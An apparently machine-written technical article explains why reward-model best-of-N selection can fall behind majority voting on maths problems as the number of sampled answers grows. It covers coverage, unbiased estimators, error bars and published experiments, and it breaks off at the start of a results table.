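# Why reward models can fall behind majority voting when many answers are sampled

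## Choosing one answer from many samples

Best-of-N selection and majority voting both choose a single answer from a language model's many attempts at the same question. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Best-of-N selection uses a second model, the reward model, to score each attempt and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods use extra computation when answering rather than during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-N. On problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, several research groups have found that as the number of attempts grows, best-of-N selection improves less than majority voting and sometimes becomes less accurate.

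### Repeated sampling and coverage

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Always taking the most likely token gives nearly the same text each time the question is asked, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities can give different text on each run. Repeated sampling uses random drawing to produce N independent solutions to one problem. The model that writes them is the solver, and N is the sampling budget. For a maths problem, each solution is a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer, and different chains can reach the same answer.

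The first thing to know about such a pile of solutions is whether it contains a correct one at all. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct. No selection rule can do better, because no rule can return a correct answer that the solver never wrote. If the solver has probability $p$ of solving a given problem in one attempt, the chance that N attempts include a success is

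$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

A solver that has a one-in-twenty chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 attempts. Coverage is the average of this probability over all the problems in a test set.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, therefore used a standard estimate: draw a pool of $M$ solutions for each problem, with $M$ at least as large as N, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of N from that pool contains a correct solution:

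$$\text{pass@}N = \text{average over problems of}\;\; 1-\binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N} .$$

For instance, if three of the eight solutions in a pool are correct, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain no correct solution. The other 18 contain at least one, so the estimate for N = 2 is 18/28, or about 0.64.

On a sample of problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems harder than grade-school level, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. In programming, this gain is immediately usable because unit tests can identify a working solution. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Maths word problems have no unit tests, so the answer has to be chosen some other way.

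### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the simplest rule, which they named self-consistency. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each solution, throw the reasoning away, and count:

$$\hat a_{\text{vote}}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a].$$

The sum is the number of solutions that end in answer $a$. Despite the name "majority", the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, so three votes out of eight can be enough.

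Majority voting needs a rule for when two answers are the same, since one solution may end in 1/2 and another in 0.5. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares mathematical answers by symbolic equality and multiple-choice answers by the chosen option. Essays and other open-ended texts are almost never identical, so majority voting cannot work on them without a separate measure of agreement.

Wang and colleagues conjectured that majority voting helps because correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones scatter across different answers. With 40 samples per problem from Google's PaLM-540B, majority voting scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single solution, written by always taking the most likely token, scored 56.5%. Majority voting needed no extra training and no second model.

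Majority voting has a ceiling. As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the solver gives that answer, so the vote settles on the solver's most probable answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct. When a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, more samples only make the vote more certain to fail. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), the vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time on the GSM8K problems where most of 32 sampled solutions were correct, and the trained verifier did slightly worse. Any real advantage for a verifier has to come from problems where correct solutions are in the minority.

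### Best-of-N selection

Here a reward model assigns a number $r(x,s_i)$ to each solution $s_i$ of problem $x$, and the final answer of the top scorer wins:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}}=\text{Ans}(s_{i^*}),\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{i} r(x,s_i).$$

How many solutions share an answer plays no part. An answer that occurs once in a thousand samples wins if its solution has the highest score. (The term is not used uniformly. The work on sampling diversity writes "Best-of-N" for what is here called coverage.)

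Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-N is right when the highest-scored correct solution beats the highest-scored wrong one. If every correct solution outscores every wrong one, a single correct sample is enough, so accuracy equals coverage. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, best-of-N effectively picks a solution at random, and accuracy stays where it was with one attempt, however many samples are drawn. Actual reward models fall in between. On one maths question that Rakhsha and colleagues examined closely, a solver that was right 30% of the time improved a good deal with best-of-N but stayed below 80% even at large N.

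### How a discriminative reward model is built

A discriminative reward model, or discriminative verifier, starts as an ordinary language model. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the next-token probabilities. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, removed that layer and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and response together. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, a small linear layer computes the score from the internal state at the last token, after the model has processed the problem and the entire solution. Scoring takes one pass because the model doesn't generate any text.

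The training examples are solutions of known quality. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to rank responses for a general assistant. For mathematics, a known final answer can replace the human judge. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem and marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct. This method also marks some solutions correct that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, started from 32,000 maths problems and collected one solution to each from ten language models. They discarded every problem that all ten had solved or all ten had missed, because such a problem offers no contrast between correct and incorrect solutions to learn from.

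Training then pushes the scores of correct solutions above those of incorrect ones. The common recipe comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. For a correct solution $s^+$ and an incorrect solution $s^-$ to the same problem, it sets the probability that $s^+$ ranks first at $\sigma(r(x,s^+)-r(x,s^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for the pair is

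$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,s^+)-r(x,s^-)\big).$$

The formula subtracts the wrong solution's score from the correct one's, converts the difference into a probability that the correct one ranks first, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the penalty. The penalty is 0.13 when the correct solution is two points ahead, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the correct solution is two points behind. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

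Some developers train a classifier instead. The model estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and the loss compares that estimate with the label, one solution at a time. Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier this way and had it predict after every token, which worked better than predicting only at the end. Both kinds are discriminative reward models.

Two other kinds of scorer differ from these. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, typically after training on steps that annotators have marked as correct, neutral or incorrect. Its user must then combine the step scores into one number, for example by taking the lowest. A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the score is the probability of the word "Yes" after the critique, averaged over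 32 critiques of the same solution.

Their opening example shows how a critique can help. Someone cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes one streaming service for 10 dollars plus two more that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off the pair. The solution being scored overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gave the saving as 42 dollars. A discriminative model scored it 0.999, while the generative verifier found the error and scored it 0.0015. One chosen example is little evidence of how often this happens, and critiques take a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues calculated that scoring 32 solutions with their small discriminative model added 2% to the computation used to write them, while generating one critique per solution with a large generative verifier took more than 1.5 times as much computation as writing the solutions. That difference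 is the main reason to want discriminative models to work.

### Eight solutions, scored twice

Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to a problem. Four give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 20. The table shows two made-up sets of scores for these solutions.

| Solution | Final answer | Scores A | Scores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
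| 4 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The vote returns 12 in either case, since it ignores the scores.

If the right answer is 12, the majority vote is right. With scores A, best-of-N is wrong because solution 4 has the highest score and its answer is 20. Yet the scores are not bad overall. The correct solutions average 0.79 and the wrong ones 0.50, and the correct solution scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. All four misranked pairs involve solution 4.

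Now suppose the correct answer is 15 and the reward model gives scores B. The solver answers 12 more often than 15, so majority voting returns the wrong answer, 12. The reward model scores all three correct solutions above all the others, so best-of-N returns 15.

At least one correct solution is present both times, so both problems count as solved for the purpose of coverage. Whoever has to choose sees only the answers and the scores, and nothing in them announces which of the two situations has come up. (Weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer, is one attempt to use both signals.)

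### Why the reward model ought to win

A reward model seems to have an advantage over majority voting because it reads the whole solution, while the vote uses only the final answer. Judging a solution also looks easier than producing one, which Cobbe and colleagues gave as a reason for training verifiers. Majority voting's accuracy can't exceed the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, but a good enough reward model could keep improving as N grows and coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rises.

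The smallest case bears this out. With two samples and ties broken at random, the vote gains nothing over a single attempt. If the two answers agree there is nothing to choose, and if they differ the choice is a coin toss. Best-of-N does better. Let $q$ be the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one. The rule succeeds when both samples are correct, or when one is correct and has the higher score, which gives

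$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,q .$$

This is larger than $p$ exactly when $q$ is above one half. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the same condition for the step from one sample to two. Pairwise training aims at a high $q$, so a reward model that has learned anything useful about the solver's work is ahead of the vote at two samples. It can still fall behind when 200 answers are sampled.

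Montgomery and colleagues point out that to beat majority voting, a verifier must side with the majority when it is right and pick out a correct minority answer when the majority is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier still worked well on solutions from a much larger solver, but they suspected that it often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. In the same experiments, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall.

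## How the gap between reward model and vote is measured

A reward model can fall behind majority voting in three ways, which published accounts often do not distinguish. As the number of sampled answers, N, grows, best-of-N accuracy may fall, level off while the vote continues to improve, or keep rising more slowly than the vote. The table gives made-up accuracies, in percent, for one vote and three reward models.

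| N | Majority vote | Reward model A | Reward model B | Reward model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 58 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 16 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 64 | 70 | 61 | 65 | 66 |
| 256 | 72 | 56 | 65 | 68 |

All three reward models are ahead of the vote at 4 samples and behind it at 16, but the practical advice differs. With reward model A, going from 16 samples to 64 lowers accuracy. With B, the extra samples cost money and barely change accuracy. With C, they still improve accuracy, though the vote would improve it more.

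All three kinds of curve occur in practice. In *RoBoN* (2025), which combines samples from several solvers, the ordinary best-of-N baselines lost accuracy at larger budgets on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and MinervaMath. At moderate budgets, curves seem to level off more often. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, computed best-of-N curves for 185 combinations of a solver, a benchmark and a scorer. The median curve came within about three points (1/32) of its best value by N = 10. In a wider set of 217 combinations, no curve had dropped more than three points below its best value by N = 64.

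The example of a slow rise uses 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge. As the number of samples increased from 1 to 64, best-of-N accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.7%, while majority voting reached 78.7%. Best-of-N scored answers by the solver's average log-probability per token, a measure of its confidence, rather than with a trained reward model.

### Gap, crossing point and distance from coverage

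Write $A_{\text{vote}}(N)$ and $A_{\text{best}}(N)$ for the two accuracies and $C(N)$ for coverage. The gap at budget N is

$$G(N)=A_{\text{vote}}(N)-A_{\text{best}}(N),$$

which is positive when the vote is ahead. The gap is zero at N = 1, and a useful reward model makes it negative at N = 2. The crossing point is the budget at which the gap turns positive and stays positive. Researchers commonly evaluate only powers of two, which locates the crossing to within a factor of two at best, and noisy curves can cross several times.

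The distances from coverage, $C(N)-A_{\text{vote}}(N)$ and $C(N)-A_{\text{best}}(N)$, give the share of problems on which the solver wrote a correct solution but the rule chose a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this distance for the vote on 500 MATH problems with the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At 256 samples, coverage was 88% and the vote's accuracy was 45%. A reward model five points behind the vote would look clearly worse in that setting, yet both rules would be more than 40 points below coverage. Coverage also keeps rising with more samples, so a rule's distance from it can widen even while the rule's accuracy improves.

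Benchmark averages can also hide differences between problems. When Sarkar and Baichoo plotted best-of-N accuracy for individual MATH500 questions, the curves spread over the full range from 0 to 1, while their average rose smoothly. A flat average can therefore combine problems where extra samples help with problems where they hurt.

### Drawing a curve from one stored pool

To measure best-of-N accuracy, researchers draw one pool of M solutions per problem, as they do for coverage, and score each solution once. They reuse this pool for every N because drawing new solutions each time would take a lot of compute. For N = 64 alone, it would mean drawing 64 solutions to each problem, checking whether the highest-scoring one is correct, and repeating this many times.

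For best-of-N there is an exact formula. Sort the pool by score from lowest to highest, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\hat A_{\text{best}}(N)=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\;y_i .$$

There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose a group of N solutions from the pool. Solution $i$ is the top scorer in a group when the other N − 1 members all come from the $i-1$ solutions below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ groups. The weight is therefore the share of groups in which solution $i$ scores highest, and the sum is the average accuracy of best-of-N over every possible group. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many pools it would average out to the true accuracy on that problem.

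*WebGPT* (2021), a study of a question-answering model that browses the web, used this method to predict how a second reward model would rate the best of n answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the version for correct and incorrect solutions. The method also works for very large pools, such as the 8,192 responses per prompt in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

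If four solutions, ordered from lowest to highest score, have correctness labels 0, 1, 1, 0, the reward model has given the top score to a wrong solution.

| N | Weights, lowest to highest score | Best-of-N | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

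For N = 3, the two correct solutions have weights 0 and 1/4, so best-of-N scores 0.25. The vote column assumes that the two wrong solutions end in different answers and that ties are broken at random. If the wrong solutions shared an answer, the vote would score 0.5 at every N. One wrong solution with the highest score is enough to lower best-of-N from 0.5 to 0 as N rises to M, because the top scorer is selected from every group that includes it and so has weight N/M.

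The accuracy of a majority vote has no simple formula because the winner depends on all the answers in a group. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes a common way to estimate it. Each trial draws N solutions without replacement from a pool of 128 and checks whether the most common valid answer is correct, and the results are averaged over 500 trials. Montgomery and colleagues likewise averaged over 1,000 draws per problem when they compared the vote with a discriminative verifier.

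So many repetitions make the right-hand end of a curve look better supported than it is. When N equals 128, all 500 draws contain the same 128 solutions. A pool of that size divides into 16 separate groups of 8 but only two separate groups of 64. For best-of-N at N = 64, the top-scored solution has half the weight, and the top two together have three quarters. Sarkar and Baichoo proved a limit on how much the best-of-N estimate for one problem can vary from pool to pool:

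$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat A_{\text{best}}(N)\big)\le \frac{N}{2eM}+\Big(\frac{N}{M}\Big)^2+\frac1M ,$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With M = 128 and N = 8 the limit is 0.023, which corresponds to a standard error of at most 15 points on that problem. At N = 64 it is 0.35. No quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25, so at that budget the formula guarantees nothing.

Some researchers draw with replacement, so the same solution can appear twice in a group and N can exceed the pool size M. This works poorly for best-of-N because, as Rakhsha and colleagues point out, the top-scored solution wins whenever it is drawn, and a resample as large as the pool includes it about 63% of the time. In Sarkar and Baichoo's stored pools of 100 solutions, the top-scored solution to each problem decides 47% of groups at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. A plateau at large N may only mean that the pool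 has run out of new solutions.

Neighbouring points on a curve share many of the solutions that the reward model scores highest. Half the time, the top-scoring solution out of 128 is among the first 64. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that its points are measured precisely, and a handful of solutions can produce a steady decline over the last few points.

### Error from the solutions and error from the problems

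These curves could have come out differently by chance if the solver had written other solutions or the benchmark had contained other problems. Resampling a pool imitates drawing new solutions but keeps the same problems. Montgomery and colleagues give intervals of about half a point either side on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Those intervals therefore apply only to the 30 problems tested.

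Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set. For an accuracy $a$ on $P$ problems, each simply right or wrong, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{a(1-a)/P}.$$

With 30 problems and 67% accuracy, the standard error is 8.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 17 points either side. If the solver always solved or always missed each problem, the choice of problems would account for all 8.6 points. When outcomes vary from draw to draw, averaging over many draws removes some of the error, though there is less of this error to remove at large N. Sarkar and Baichoo found that about three quarters of the variance at N = 64 lay between problems. At that proportion, averaging over many draws would reduce the standard error to 7.4 points.

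Results from a single run are even noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and reports that accuracy with one attempt per problem varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on the smallest benchmarks, because each problem counts for more of the score. On a benchmark with 30 problems, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points.

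More samples per problem do not make up for a shortage of problems. Thirty problems with 128 solutions each give 3,840 verdicts, but Miller warns against treating these as independent, because solutions to the same problem share its difficulty. Bay and Yearick express the loss as an effective number of samples. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two solutions to the same problem, then $m$ solutions are worth

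$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating the solver's average accuracy. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\rho$ was 0.47, so 10,000 solutions per problem were worth about two.

The gap between vote and reward model is easier to estimate than either accuracy, because both rules face the same problems and choose from the same solutions. A very hard problem lowers both. Miller's paired formula uses only the difference $d_j$ between the two rules on each problem $j$:

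$$\text{SE}(G)=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(d)/P}.$$

Suppose the vote and the reward model are both right or both wrong on 24 of 30 problems, and of the other six, the vote gets four right and the reward model two. The gap is 6.7 points, with a standard error of 8.2 points when the results are paired by problem, so chance could easily have produced it. If the two accuracies were treated as coming from separate experiments, the standard error would be about 12 points. With 500 problems and the same rates of disagreement, the paired standard error falls to 2.0 points, and a 6.7-point gap becomes convincing.

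Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that two models had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, for an unpaired comparison to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing still requires enough problems, however. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of whether compressed reward models make different choices, began with 200 problems and 256 solutions to each. That set was too small to detect effects below two points, so the final experiment used 1,000 problems with 64 solutions each.

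### What it takes to certify a whole curve

People pick out a curve's peak or crossing point after seeing every point, and separate intervals for each N don't account for this selection. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore require a band that contains the true accuracy at all budgets at once with 95% probability, and they calculate how many solutions such a band needs.

Take a fixed list of $P$ problems, budgets up to $N_{\max}$, and a band that extends $\varepsilon$ either side. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible method needs

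$$\frac{N_{\max}}{\varepsilon}+\min\!\Big(P,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)+\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2}$$

solutions in the worst case. Here $s$ is a limit on the variance from the solver's luck on each problem, added up along the curve. The middle term is the cost of telling the problems apart.

The term $N_{\max}/\varepsilon$ accounts for the solutions needed to rule out rare ones with very high scores, which matter a great deal for reward models. Suppose that about one solution in 700 is wrong but outscores every correct one. Such solutions hardly affect accuracy at N = 1, but a group of 64 has a 9% chance of containing one, so they could lower best-of-64 accuracy by up to nine points. A sample of a few hundred solutions could easily include none of them. With $N_{\max}$ = 64 and a band of 1/32 either side, the term comes to 2,048 solutions.

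The recommended method visits every problem once per round, with fresh solutions each time, and compares the rounds in pairs. When two visits to the same problem give different verdicts, the difference can only come from randomness in the solver's solutions. The number of such disagreements therefore shows how wide the band has to be, and differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the width. On the 100 MMLU-Pro questions, 6,400 solutions were enough for an unbiased estimate at all 64 budgets. Certifying the curve to within 1/32 took 79,133 solutions with the paired method and would have taken 192,000 with a conventional fixed design.

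An ordinary bootstrap band, built by resampling the solutions within each problem, missed some part of the true curve in 58 of 925 test runs, or 6.3%, close to the intended 5%. But nothing guarantees its error rate on other data. The paired method had no misses in 3,255 runs.

Sarkar and Baichoo advise researchers to report a band instead of a bare curve and to choose N from the band. Researchers can also use bands to compare methods, since the vote is ahead wherever the bottom of its band lies above the top of the best-of-N band. In the MMLU-Pro study, this method showed with at least 90% confidence that coverage exceeded best-of-64 accuracy by more than 12 points. The vote led best-of-64 by only two points, and bands that extend three points either side normally overlap at that distance. The evidence for the vote's lead comes from a separate reference run of 409,448 solutions.

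The band so far covers only the listed problems. To cover new problems of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen it by an amount that depends on the number of problems. For 64 budgets and 95% confidence, their formula adds 36 percentage points on each side with 30 problems and 6 with 1,000. The formula is cautious, but it suggests that a curve from one year's AIME can establish little about mathematics problems in general.

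### Choices that move the result

Answer matching affects the vote more than the reward model. Suppose three solutions end in 1/2, two in 0.5 and four in 2/3. If the matching program doesn't recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, the vote returns 2/3, although five of the nine solutions agree on one half. Best-of-N doesn't group answers, so matching errors affect it only if the grader misjudges the one answer it returns. A poor matching program can therefore make a reward model look better than it is. Bay and Yearick left out the vote's accuracy for one set of MATH results because their program for extracting numbers couldn't read the answers.

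Ties matter for both rules. Reward models often compute scores in a 16-bit number format that leaves few distinct values. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 64 solutions to a problem had only 32 to 39 different scores, and on 12–15% of problems two or more solutions shared the top score. To handle ties, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies best-of-N to generated images, adjusts the estimator slightly by giving each tied candidate the average verdict of its group. This is equivalent to choosing among them at random. If the top two solutions in the four-solution example had tied, best-of-4 accuracy would be 0.5 instead of 0. Taking the first tied solution gives the same result on average, as long as the pool is still in its original order.

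Unfinished solutions can bias the comparison in favor of the vote. Montgomery and colleagues capped solutions at 16,000 tokens, and a solver that reaches such a limit may stop before giving an answer. Such a solution is not counted in the vote, but a reward model can still score it, and if it gets the top score, best-of-N fails on that problem. Removing unfinished solutions before scoring avoids this bias, so a study should report whether it did so.

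A plot with only N on the horizontal axis doesn't show the compute used for scoring. This hardly matters for a verifier that needs as little compute as the one Montgomery and colleagues trained, but it matters when a reward model with 70 billion parameters scores a solver with one billion. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so scoring would take about 70 times as much compute as writing the solutions. With equal compute, the vote could have some 70 times as many samples, although it might gain little from them. In Bay and Yearick's MATH experiment, the vote's accuracy barely changed after 64 samples.

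### Whether a reward-model benchmark predicts behaviour at large N

Testing a reward model on hundreds of solutions per problem takes a lot of work, so a simpler benchmark would be useful if it predicted the results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

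They then tested 113 reward models in best-of-N selection. A single model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, including GSM8K, MATH and a programming test. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model to use with 16 samples.

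The correlation is much weaker evidence about the gap at large N, because it compares reward models with one another and could be just as high if every one of them did worse than majority voting. Rare scoring errors are also unlikely to appear in only 16 samples from one solver. If one solution in 500 is wrong but gets an unbeatable score, the chance that a set contains such a solution is 0.8% for four samples, about 3% for 16, and 40% for 256.

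## Experiments in which the vote overtakes the reward model

A useful reward model is ahead of the vote at two samples, so a single comparison in which it is behind at 32 or 128 is enough to show that the vote overtook it somewhere in between. Only results at several budgets can show where that happened, and whether best-of-N accuracy fell or just rose more slowly than the vote's.

### Early results, 2021 to 2024

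The oldest evidence concerns the reward model alone. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on solutions from a solver of the same size. When the verifier chose among 100 solutions per problem, the small solver slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver given one attempt. But accuracy on grade-school problems fell when the verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions per problem. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search turns up more "adversarial" solutions, meaning wrong ones that fool the verifier, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit of searching further.

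Cobbe and colleagues also tried a vote among only the highest-scored solutions. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among the top three to five, and with 3,200, among about the top 30. Agreement among several high-scored solutions was therefore a better guide than the top score alone. However, they give no result for an ordinary vote among all the solutions, which Wang and colleagues proposed only the following year. The experiment shows that best-of-N can lose accuracy at large budgets, but not whether an ordinary vote would have been more accurate.

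In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested majority voting, best-of-N selection and weighted voting on up to 10,000 samples per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct each solved 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that did well on the reasoning part of RewardBench, scored the answers. All three methods improved at first and levelled off at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising. For the 8B solver on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage by about 20 problems out of 128. The largest gain for any selection method was about one problem, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

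A plateau in both methods is a different finding from the reward model losing to the vote. Majority voting must level off at its ceiling, but a reward model has no such limit, so its plateau means it mostly failed to pick out the rare correct solutions in the extra samples.

Those rare solutions might have reached the right answer by luck, leaving a reward model no sound reasoning to detect. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller solver's GSM8K solutions that ended in the correct answer. More than 90% of them contained correct reasoning. On problems that the solver got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer is wrong. So at least on GSM8K, a better scorer would have had sound reasoning to detect.

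*VerifierQ* (2024) reports an early case in which every verifier it compared did worse than the majority vote on MATH. The verifiers score a solution step by step, and they may have lost because they were so small, at 1.1 billion parameters. On the easier GSM8K, the best of them kept improving as the number of solutions grew.

### A small verifier and solvers of four sizes

The most detailed evidence comes from Montgomery and colleagues, who in October 2025 described their work as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of how discriminative verifiers behave as more answers are sampled. They trained their verifier from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 11,420 groups of solutions to maths problems. Some of the solutions came from models in the same family as the solvers in the test. To discourage extreme scores, they added a mild penalty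 on the square of each score to the pairwise loss. The average difference between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions grew during training, so the verifier learned to tell them apart.

The main solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote 128 solutions to each AIME problem and 64 to each question in LiveBench Math and GPQA. LiveBench Math is designed to limit overlap with training data, and GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives accuracies in percent for groups of 32 solutions drawn from these, averaged over 1,000 draws per problem.

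| Test | One attempt | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Lead of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 5.8 |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 2.9 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 | −0.4 |

Using the verifier for best-of-N beat a single attempt on all four tests, by 2 to 12 points. But majority voting over the same solutions improved accuracy more on the three mathematics tests. On AIME 2025, it added 14.7 points, compared with 8.9 for best-of-N. The two methods were about equally accurate on GPQA, even though the verifier had trained only on mathematics.

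Montgomery and colleagues also tested the rules with 2 to 128 samples. They report that best-of-N accuracy on the AIME soon levelled off and even fell. On AIME 2024, the vote's accuracy rose from about 76% with four samples to 83.4% with 32, a range over which best-of-N improved little. These curves come closest to showing the whole trend in one experiment, with the same verifier, solver and problems.

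A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to judge a solver with 32 billion, but that mismatch can't fully explain why best-of-N fell behind the vote. Montgomery and colleagues repeated the AIME experiment with solvers of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the same family. They report that, across the series, best-of-N was slightly behind the vote at small budgets and far behind at large ones. The smallest solver is the model from which they built the verifier, so in that case the two were the same size.

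The verifier may also have been at a disadvantage because it scored only part of the solver's output. These solvers produce a long stretch of reasoning and then a shorter written solution, and Montgomery and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring. They therefore trained a second verifier that received both. Its best-of-N accuracy on a separate validation set was lower than the first verifier's, so the results in the table come from the better-performing version.

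In a further test, they cut off the solver's reasoning at various lengths up to 16,384 tokens and drew 32 samples at each length. Best-of-N again fell behind majority voting as the limit rose. The trend may therefore be related to the amount of computation per solution as well as the number of solutions, though this test used only the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

These results come from small tests. On 30 problems, a lead of 4.3 points is 1.3 problems and a lead of 5.8 points is 1.7, so over both years of the AIME the vote was ahead by about three problems out of 60. The last point on the best-of-N curve for AIME 2024, at N = 128, depends on 30 solutions, the top-scored one for each problem.

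The best reason to believe the trend in this study is that it recurred. The vote was ahead on three mathematics tests, and its lead grew with the number of sampled answers for solvers of several sizes. These results are less independent than they may seem, because the four solvers were tested on the same 60 AIME problems and one verifier scored all their work.

### Larger samples of problems

Rakhsha and colleagues provide better statistical evidence that the reward model does worse than the vote at a large budget. They were testing a new selection rule meant to improve on best-of-N, but they also report results for plain best-of-N and the plain vote at N = 128. They took 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, drew 512 solutions to each question and split these into four separate groups of 128.

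The solvers were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) and GRM (3 billion) were the best reward models of their sizes on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Rakhsha and colleagues later added a newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. The table shows the accuracies on MATH500 in percent.

| Solver | Majority vote | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Best-of-N, GRM | Best-of-N, Skywork |
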